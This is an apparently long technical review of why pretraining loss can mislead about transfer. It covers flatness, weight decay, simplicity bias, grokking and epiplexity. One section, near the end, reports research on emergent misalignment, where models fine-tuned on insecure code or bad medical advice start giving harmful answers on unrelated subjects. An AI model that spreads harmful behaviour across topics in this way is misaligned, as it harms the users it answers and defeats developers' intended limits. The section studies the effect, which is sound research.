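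The jitter has a particular shape. When a model's probabilities are exactly right, the covariance of the noise in its gradients equals the Hessian. The noise therefore pushes the weights hardest in the steepest directions, up the walls of the valley, and not at all along its floor. The slope of the walls pulls them back. With a small learning rate η and one example per batch, these effects balance when the weights are spread around the floor with a variance of about η/2 in each steep direction. Putting that variance into the formula above gives an average extra loss of

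(η/4) · Tr(H)

This extra loss is greater where the valley is narrower. So as the weights bounce between the walls, they drift along the floor towards wider places, even though the loss on the floor is the same everywhere.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a small learning rate, SGD that starts at a minimum drifts along the set of minima in the direction that reduces Tr(H) fastest. The drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, which is on the order of a million steps when η is 0.001. Larger batches slow the drift further because they contain less noise.

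The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth, connected surface and that the network is already on it. It also covers only plain SGD, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. The theorem is therefore a plausible explanation of the experimental results, but they do not follow from it.

### Does flatness cause better transfer?

The measurements fit the theory. On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and 55.7% accuracy, while the adversarial network had a trace of 19.3 and 50.2% accuracy. As training continued after the loss levelled off, the trace fell and accuracy rose, by 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data. Among networks of different sizes trained on the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger networks do better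 because they can represent every solution a smaller network can, plus some flatter ones.

They also prove that flatness helps in one simple case with new inputs. A one-layer transformer must fill in a hidden bracket in a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One solution is to count the brackets of each kind. Another uses many neurons with random weights, whose outputs happen to add up to the right answer. Both have zero loss. The new task is to find the difference between the two counts in any string, balanced or not. With n training examples from the new task, the flattest solution leads to perfect performance with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

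The counting solution is flatter because only one of its neurons is active at a time. In the random solution, many neurons are active at once and their positive and negative contributions cancel. Small changes to the weights upset this balance.

It is doubtful how far this connection extends to realistic networks. Dinh and colleagues pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum sharper without changing the function it computes. In the two-weight model, for example, both solutions predict u · w · x = x for every input, including those far outside the training data, but one has a trace 50 times as large as the other. Flatness alone therefore can't determine how a network behaves on new inputs.

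A defender of flatness can reply that training doesn't choose arbitrary rescalings. If SGD drifts towards flat minima, it will tend to undo an artificial rescaling, so the flatness of similarly trained networks may be comparable. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can respond to it differently.

Researchers have also devised measures of sharpness that don't change when a network's weights are rescaled, but results with these measures haven't supported the general claim that flatter networks generalise better. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), on image classifiers and on BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. Sharpness correlated poorly with generalisation and mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks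 had lower OOD error.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* applied Liu and colleagues' flatness measure, the trace of the Hessian, to models pretrained on molecules written as text. The trace fell steadily during pretraining, but performance after fine-tuning levelled off and fluctuated. A lower trace went with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, because they compared models with equal loss, and here the loss fell along with the trace. But it does mean that flatness is a poor guide to choosing a checkpoint during ordinary pretraining.

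### Weight decay

Language model developers usually set weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied this setting while pretraining models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including medical questions, mathematics and reading comprehension.

The table compares the setting that gave the lowest validation loss with the one that gave the best average accuracy after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

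| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The clearest conflict between validation loss and performance after fine-tuning is in the last row. With weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the validation losses were 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but the two models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with the lowest. The highest loss exceeds the lowest by about 0.1, far more than the differences between Liu and colleagues' networks, and these models were trained on real text.

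Han and colleagues found that linear probes for sentiment and topic were generally more accurate on models trained with stronger weight decay. They suggest that these models have less to learn during fine-tuning because the useful information is already easy to extract. This agrees with Mehri and Schütze's finding that linear probe accuracy predicts which relations generalise after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay also reduced the rank of some attention matrices, which limits the patterns they can represent, and narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Because weight decay changed all of these together, the experiment doesn't establish which of them improved fine-tuning.

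Very strong weight decay badly harmed pretraining, and models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning. Each group contained at most ten models, so the strength of that relationship is uncertain.

### Deep and wide networks

A network with a fixed number of parameters can have many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two standard transformers with 3 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. One had 512 layers and the other had 128 layers that were twice as wide. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss, but the two networks' average scores on 14 benchmarks were almost identical (52.2 for the wide one and 52.3 for the deep one).

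The networks differed more on some individual tasks than on average. The deep network scored 38.1 on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 35.3 for the wide one. The wide network scored higher on HellaSwag, 65.9 to 64.9. This fits the idea that depth helps with problems that take several steps, but the networks also had different learning rates. At the wide network's learning rate, the deep network averaged only 49.4. The result shows that a lower loss need not bring a higher average score, but it is weak evidence that depth was the reason.

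Small differences in benchmark scores can also be due to the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of fine-tuning the base version of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the distribution the test examples came from. Most of the differences between runs would therefore have disappeared with a large enough test set. For the large version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the differences would have remained.

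### When further pretraining makes transfer worse

A single training run offers a cleaner comparison, because the architecture, data and settings stay the same. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes a 46-million-parameter network trained on nearly 50,000 hours of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Late in pretraining, the network's loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average accuracy after fine-tuning on 23 tasks also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%.

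This drop is probably exaggerated, because the 59.05% checkpoint was chosen as the best-scoring of those tested. But a network trained on a larger collection also lost about two points, and its score fell on 16 of the 23 tasks. In a third network, the loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 while linear probe accuracy fell from 52.98% to 51.71%. Training ran for 30 to 50 passes over the recordings, so some of the late improvement in loss may have been memorisation.

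Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the chemical language models, because their pretraining loss was measured on molecules held out of training. A model with 4.9 million parameters was trained for four passes over 42 billion tokens. Its loss kept falling on the held-out molecules and on the molecules used in the downstream tests. However, accuracy after fine-tuning levelled off early, and lower pretraining loss was associated with worse linear probe results on 26 of 36 tasks. The model therefore got better at predicting the text of new molecules but not at predicting their properties.

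Lowering the loss by using larger models instead of longer training usually improved performance under both fine-tuning and linear probing.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues describe a similar effect in ordinary language models, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After both were fine-tuned on instructions and suitable responses, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that a change of the same size to the weights does more damage to what it has already learned.

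This does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, whose networks became flatter and transferred better with more training. Their networks had already reached the lowest possible loss, and the theory describes movement between solutions with the same loss. OLMo-1B's loss was still falling, and the theory does not imply that a network must become less sensitive during that stage.

### A warning sign in the activations

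Since loss can miss these differences, it would be useful to have another measurement that reveals them before the network is tested on new data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for one in image classifiers. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, weight decay and seeds. All the networks had over 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on the test images. Chou and colleagues then used linear probes to test each network on object classes it had not been trained on.

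For each original class, the activations in the layer before the output form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measured how easily a linear classifier could separate these clouds, using the number of random directions needed to keep them separable:

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + R⁻²))

P is the number of classes. R measures the size of the clouds relative to their distance from the origin. D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which each cloud varies, giving more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds in ways that do little to separate them.

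A lower effective dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, but it predicted worse performance on the new classes. The suggested explanation is that the network has kept only the few features that distinguish its training classes and lost others that the new classes require. Within five architectures, Chou and colleagues found that effective dimension had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with accuracy on the new classes, but only 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on the original classes.

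They also tested the measure on public networks trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, the software library PyTorch offers an older set of weights and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. In one case, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but a linear probe's accuracy at recognising car models fell from 54.0% to 40.5%, and the effective dimension fell from 11.35 to 9.19. Over 126 comparisons, choosing the weights with the higher dimension and utility gave the better result 73% of the time, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy did so only 37%.

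Effective dimension gave the right prediction on only one of nine datasets for the largest vision transformer in the comparison. Untrained networks also have a high effective dimension, so the measure is informative only among networks that already perform well. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on CIFAR-10 images with added noise or other damage, where the classes stayed the same. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks instead of training linear probes, the older and newer weights eventually reached similar accuracy.

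### Average loss and rare correct answers

Loss can also be misleading because it averages over everything a model predicts, while some later uses depend on how the model distributes probability among possible answers. Developers often sample many answers from a model and select the best, or use reinforcement learning to make successful answers more likely. Both methods require the model to produce a good answer at least occasionally.

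Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 0.9 on 90% of questions and one in a million on the rest. B has a lower average loss on the correct answers (1.48 against 2.30, using natural logarithms) and does far better if each model gets one attempt. But with 50 attempts per question and a reliable way of recognising a correct answer, A succeeds on 99.5% of questions and B on about 90%.

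*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang, Foster and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage by how much probability a model gives to good responses, and shows that adequate coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as choosing the best of many samples to succeed. The paper also proves that ordinary next-token training tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than it improves cross-entropy. Models with low loss therefore often succeed with these methods, but the model with the lower cross-entropy can still do worse than the other.

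### Why the loss curves still fit so well

Most of the tight curves in the previous section relate one loss to another, or to performance without further training, whereas most of the exceptions here appear after someone fine-tunes the network or trains a probe on it. The chemical language models show both patterns in the same checkpoints, since their loss on new molecules kept improving while their usefulness for predicting properties did not. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay barely moved the loss-to-loss curve, but they tested their models without fine-tuning, so their result is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that weight decay changes how well a model adapts.

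Gaps of two to seven points matter when choosing between two models, but they barely change a curve fitted to models that range from very weak to strong. Averaging also hides larger gaps. On HANS, the 100 BERT models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. In the other category, where the same-words shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. If two models differed by 50 points there and matched everywhere else, their averages over the six categories would differ by only about 8 points.

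Being near the lowest possible loss explains less of the difference in transfer between models than Liu and colleagues' experiments might suggest. Models at that point have almost the same loss, so any remaining differences in transfer must have another source. But the EEG and chemical models, and the language models with different weight decay, were still improving or differed measurably in loss, and some with lower loss still transferred worse.

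In Liu and colleagues' comparisons and in each of Han and colleagues' model groups, every network learned from the same source of data, so differences in how much structure the data contained can't explain why some networks transferred better than others. The cause must be the network or the training procedure, and the kind of solution they favour.

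## Does a preference for simple solutions help on new data?

Training may reach some solutions rather than others because it favours simple ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, would help on new data if the rules that matter in the world are usually simple.

The standard definition of simplicity comes from algorithmic information theory, where the Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate this length for every function, so experiments use substitutes, such as how far a compression algorithm can shrink a list of the function's outputs.

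### Simple functions take up more of weight space

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, argues that choosing a program at random favours simple functions. Suppose a computer's memory holds T bits and a function needs a program of only C bits. The remaining T − C bits can take any values without affecting the result, so at least 2^(T−C) of the 2^T possible memory contents compute that function, a share of at least 2^(−C). This share is about one in a thousand for a function that needs 10 bits and about one in a billion for one that needs 30.

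Something similar seems to happen with the weights of a network. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, almost all of which the network can represent. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function came out. Some functions appeared vastly more often than others, and all the frequent ones were simple. The results fitted an upper limit on the probability of a function f,

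P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is its approximate complexity and a and b are constants.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether networks generalise because of this bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and choosing one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test half.

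They then weakened the bias toward simple functions by using larger initial weights. This works in networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the usual ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The networks with a weaker bias were much worse at learning simple target functions, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. It still failed because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. But if the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), each level of complexity is about 1,000 times as likely as the level 100 bits below it, and nearly all random networks compute complex functions.

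Some of these experiments sampled weights at random, and others compared random sampling with training and found similar results. This similarity supports an assumption Valle Pérez and colleagues had to make, that gradient descent picks among the zero-error solutions roughly in proportion to the weight space they occupy. However, all the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the results explain why networks generalise at all but not what happens when the distribution shifts.

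### Where the bias comes from

The preference for simple solutions is present before training starts. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random weights, for example by how rapidly the output varied across the input space. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, also kept complexity low. With other activation functions, deeper networks and larger weights gave more complex functions. The width of the network did not affect complexity.

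Random transformers also produced simple sequences. But not all neural networks have this bias toward simplicity. Teney and colleagues built one with no preference for low frequencies, which could be trained by gradient descent but was practically useless. Simplicity bias in this sense therefore comes mainly from the architecture, although training can also add biases.

### Circuit efficiency and grokking

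A second argument is about the size of the weights rather than the number of weight settings. Researchers developed it to explain grokking, in which a network first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on test data, then becomes accurate on the test data after much more training.

A standard example is modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it can fit by memorising each answer or by learning a method that works for every pair.

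Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay decides between the two. With weight decay, training minimises

L = L_data + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where L_data is the usual loss, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a circuit gives the right answers, larger weights can still lower L_data by making those answers more confident, but they also raise the penalty. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights of total size 30 and the general circuit needs 20. Their penalties are 450α and 200α, so shifting the work to the general circuit lowers L even though every training answer is already correct.

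Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly. The network memorises first, and the general circuit gradually takes over.

The memorising circuit must store each new training pair, while the general circuit already covers it. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient. They checked the underlying assumption by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data to learn the general method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the general ones did not.

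The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs and then continued training on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, its test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As predicted, this threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, because a stronger penalty affects both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs settled at an intermediate test accuracy when the subset was near the threshold size, including one at 83%.

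The theory predicted behaviour that nobody had reported, which is unusually good evidence for a mechanism. The evidence also shows that memorising is more efficient when there is too little data, so the efficient solution isn't always the general one. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours efficient solutions.

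In these experiments the training and test pairs again came from the same distribution. A network that has really learned modular addition would also be right on a shifted selection of pairs, such as only those with large numbers. In a language model, many circuits each perform part of the computation. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter there too, but note that it is harder to define when no single circuit fits the data perfectly.

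### Simple by which measure?

Addition modulo 113 is simple enough to write as a one-line program, but raising one input by 1 can change the output from 112 to 0. It is therefore complex by the measures in *Neural Redshift*, which count rapid variation as complexity.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that grokking results from this mismatch. They replaced ReLU with activation functions learned for each task. An outer training loop adjusted the function's shape, and an inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with it so that it would work from any starting weights. On modular addition, the learned function looked like a sine wave, and networks using it reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast, with essentially no delay. A single activation function learned for 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with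 19.9% for ReLU.

The two explanations of grokking are compatible. The architecture could affect how slowly the general circuit forms, which Varma and colleagues leave unexplained, while weight decay favours that circuit over the memorising one once it has formed. The claim that networks prefer simple solutions is too vague to predict much without a specified measure of simplicity.

### A bound that allows for distribution shift

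Parameter counting also leads to mathematical guarantees. Valle Pérez and colleagues used an existing theorem to limit a network's expected error rate ε on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ) ] / (m − 1)

P(U) is the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training examples. If P(U) is 2^(−100) for 1,001 examples and δ is 0.05, the expected error is at most about 8%. The guarantee assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.), so it doesn't cover OOD data.

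The same assumption limits singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many weight settings compute the same function. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings, increases the probability of those that predict the observed labels well, and averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their probability.

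Bushnaq derives a bound for such a learner without the i.i.d. assumption. The weights start with equal probability everywhere in a large cube, the labels are binary, and a fixed probabilistic program generates each label from its input. The inputs can be anything, in any order. For any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε (now a number of bits rather than an error rate), the learner's total expected loss over N examples satisfies

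total loss of learner ≤ total loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε

The term C plays the part of description length. It is

C(w*, ε) = −log₂( volume of W(w*, ε) / volume of the cube )

where W(w*, ε) contains every weight setting whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. If these settings fill 1/1024 of the cube, C is 10 bits. C depends only on the function that w* computes, so rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves it the same, which avoids one of the objections to flatness.

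The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to a whole sequence of labels is the average, over the cube, of the probability that each weight setting gives to it. The settings in W(w*, ε) fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the cube, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does, so the average is at least 2^(−C − Nε) times that probability. Taking negative logarithms gives the bound. The proof never averages over inputs, so the bound holds whether or not later inputs resemble earlier ones.

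The example of the round red objects shows how much this guarantees. Suppose networks that use the colour rule fill half the cube, networks that use the correct shape rule fill 1/1024 of it, and the training data rules out all other networks. Suppose also that each rule gives probability 1 to its answers. After training, the learner gives the shape rule a probability of only 1/513, so it is almost sure to misclassify the first red square, with a loss of about 9 bits. Once it sees the correct label, it rules out the colour rule and makes no more mistakes. Its total loss, including about 1 bit during training, is 10 bits, the most the bound allows.

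So the bound limits the total extra loss a learner incurs while learning the right rule, provided it keeps receiving correct labels after the shift. The bound doesn't guarantee that a network with frozen weights will do well on its first unfamiliar inputs. If C is 1,000 bits and the last 1,000 of 10,000 examples are of a new kind, the bound allows an extra loss of 1 bit on each of them, which is as bad as guessing.

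There is also a gap between this learner and real training. Gradient descent finds one weight setting and doesn't average over all of them. Mingard and colleagues' comparison suggests that the two often behave alike, but only on data without a shift. Nor has anyone established how large C is for a realistic network. Matching w* on every possible input is a stricter requirement than matching it on average over the training distribution, so C should generally be larger than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory. (Bushnaq's post suggests the opposite near its end, apparently by mistake.)

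It is also uncertain whether functions with short programs have a small C in real architectures. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes an unsuccessful attempt to prove something like this for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Unused bits in a computer's memory can take any value, but an unused neuron in a transformer must stay switched off, which restricts its weights. A short program may therefore take up less of weight space than the counting argument implies.

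### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

The colour rule is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A bias towards simplicity can cause this failure, because a shortcut is often simpler than the rule people want the network to learn.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure the strength of simplicity bias. Each feature predicted the label perfectly, but the features differed in complexity, defined as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A single threshold separated the two classes on the simplest feature, while on the others the classes alternated in five or seven bands.

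Another experiment used images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. To find out which part a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one part at random between images and left the other alone. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference, so the network had ignored the vehicles. Its confidence stayed high even when the digit and vehicle came from different classes.

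The networks still relied on the simplest feature in a dataset where a rule using it could be at most 95% accurate and a rule using the other features could reach 100%. Combining several networks didn't solve the problem, and neither did training on deliberately perturbed inputs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a general definition of features and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

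Features in real data are rarely separated this cleanly, so the artificial datasets probably exaggerate how completely networks ignore the harder feature. The effect was milder for the 100 BERT models on real text, since some of them had partly learned the grammar.

A preference for simple solutions helps on new data if the simplest rule that fits the training data, by whatever measure of simplicity the network's bias follows, also holds in the new distribution. This can fail when the training data doesn't rule out a simpler shortcut. For example, if every training circle is red and every square is blue, a network can classify shapes by colour, and adding enough red squares and blue circles would fix that. It can also fail when the correct rule is more complex than the network readily learns, in which case accuracy will suffer on familiar data too.

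*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a very simple solution that appears to work on a problem such as object recognition is probably a shortcut, because such problems resisted engineers for decades. It uses a small network to detect shortcuts in a dataset, on the assumption that whatever the network learns easily is suspect. That assumption would be wrong for modular addition, where the correct rule is short.

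### Changing the bias

If simplicity bias comes from design choices, people can adjust it to suit the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues compared ReLU with learned activation functions on more than 20 datasets. For classifying ordinary images, learning the function gave little improvement, and learning that started from ReLU produced a function very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use.

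Learned activation functions were clearly better when the same networks instead had to predict an image's class as a number on a continuous scale, which requires sharper changes in the output. On this task, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Across 16 tables of real-world data, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data with a series of sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed this gap. The best level of complexity differed from one table to another.

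Another experiment tested shortcuts using images from ten classes that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Both parts predicted the label during training. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy fell to the chance level of 10% when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the photographs made the network use them more, with the same training images. With enough training, however, the network came to rely mainly on the digits again.

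Teney and colleagues learned that activation function using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know in advance which feature would remain reliable. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that the bias plays different roles in different types of image task, so there may be no single best setting even within one field.

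### Narrow and general solutions in language models

Fine-tuning can test which of two solutions training favours in a large model. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful answer, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It can occur even when fine-tuning trains only a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the model's weights.

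At least two solutions fit such data. The narrow one is to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before, and the general one is to give harmful answers on any subject.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they added a KL-divergence penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. They then measured each solution's efficiency (its loss on the fine-tuning data for a given size of change to the model) and stability (how little that loss rose when they perturbed the solution). The general solution was more efficient and more stable. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one.

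This result, from a much larger model, agrees with the circuit-efficiency account, except that here "give harmful answers" may be efficient because pretraining has already taught the model to represent harmfulness in general. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. How simple a solution is for a pretrained model therefore seems to depend on what the model has already learned. A general solution also isn't necessarily desirable. A developer who wanted a change limited to medical answers would regard this as a failure to generalise correctly.

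The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of efficiency from that of training loss, because the general solution also tended to fit the fine-tuning data better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules with one model and one dataset. None gave better behaviour on unrelated subjects at a similar or lower training loss, so changing the schedule apparently wasn't enough to produce a narrow solution that fitted equally well.

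Other experiments suggest that details of the data matter more than a stable preference for general solutions would imply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length explained most of an apparent effect in which a few harmless examples reversed misalignment almost immediately. With lengths equalised, the models could again be pushed back and forth between harmful and harmless behaviour. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily when the test prompts are similar in underlying structure to the fine-tuning prompts and leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. The efficiency of the two solutions alone doesn't explain why misalignment from the same kind of fine-tuning spreads to some prompts more than others.

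## What is epiplexity, and how is it measured?

Changing the data moved the loss-to-loss curves more than any other change researchers made to a model's training. Epiplexity is an attempt to measure one way datasets differ, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) coined the word from "epistemic complexity" in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They argue that older measures of information fail to capture this structure because they don't depend on how much computation the learner can do.

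### Why entropy and Kolmogorov complexity don't measure structure

Entropy measures unpredictability. A file of random coin flips has the highest entropy possible for its length, yet a network can learn almost nothing from it.

Entropy also can't increase through deterministic computation. This is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is short too. If the random numbers used in training come from a formula, as they usually do on a computer, the whole process is deterministic and creates no entropy. But it produced a network of tens of millions of weights that played better than any human.

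Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, has similar problems. *Meaningful Information* notes that a string of coin flips is almost always its own shortest program, so its complexity is near the maximum even though every bit is noise. AlphaZero's weights have low complexity because a short program containing the game rules and the training algorithm would eventually output them.

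An older measure, sophistication, counts only the structural part. It describes a string by specifying a set of strings and then identifying the string within that set. The string's sophistication is the complexity of the simplest set in which it looks like a random member. For a sequence of coin flips, the set of all strings of the same length meets this condition, so the sophistication is close to zero.

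Mathematicians know only a few strings with high sophistication, all of them contrived, according to Plus Magazine's *Information is sophistication*. Finzi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding them to a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which implies that no formal system can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand. They add that many complex objects, such as the swirls in two mixing fluids, have a short description given enough computing power to simulate them from a simple starting point.

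### The definition

Epiplexity builds on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest total description. The total is the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded with the model's predictions. A token that the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so the length of the encoded data is the model's loss summed over the dataset.

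Suppose the data are coin flips that come up heads 90% of the time, and heads is slightly more likely after heads. The table compares three programs that might describe these flips. The lengths are invented.

| Program | Its length | Total for 10,000 flips | Total for 1,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both sides as equally likely | 100 bits | 10,100 | 1,000,100 |
| Knows that 90% are heads | 150 bits | 4,840 | 469,150 |
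| Also uses the previous flip | 400 bits | 4,990 | 459,400 |

With 10,000 flips, the third program saves 100 bits on the data but is 250 bits longer than the second, so the second has the smaller total. With a million flips, the third program saves 10,000 bits on the data, which more than offsets its extra length.

Finzi and colleagues add a compute limit. They allow only programs that can both generate a dataset of n bits and calculate the probability of any such dataset within T(n) steps. Let P* be the allowed program with the shortest expected total description of a dataset X:

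P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

|P| is the program's length in bits, and E is an average over the datasets that the source might have produced. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are the two parts of this shortest description:

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

If the table listed every allowed program, the epiplexity of the coin flips would be 150 bits for the smaller dataset and 400 for the larger one. A bigger dataset usually has higher epiplexity, because finer patterns become worth describing.

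### Two theorems

The compute limit matters most for data that look random but aren't. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into a string of n bits that no fast test can reliably tell from coin flips. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Write G(U_k) for the generator's output on a random seed, and ε(k) for the tiny advantage that the best fast test has over guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that

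n − 2 − n·ε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + n·ε(k)

for a fixed constant c. In words, a fast learner sees almost nothing but noise in the output and finds almost no structure in it. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, their Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but their time-bounded entropy is about a million.

The proof turns any successful predictor into a test. Suppose a fast program gives some n-bit strings a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which saves at least t bits on each. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. Checking whether a string is one of them is itself a fast test, so the generator's output passes it with probability at most 2^−t + ε(k). Adding up these bounds for every t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most about 1 + n·ε(k) bits.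 A tiny program that treats all strings as equally likely already gives a total description of little more than n bits. The program in the shortest total description can therefore be longer than this tiny program by at most about 1 + n·ε(k) bits.

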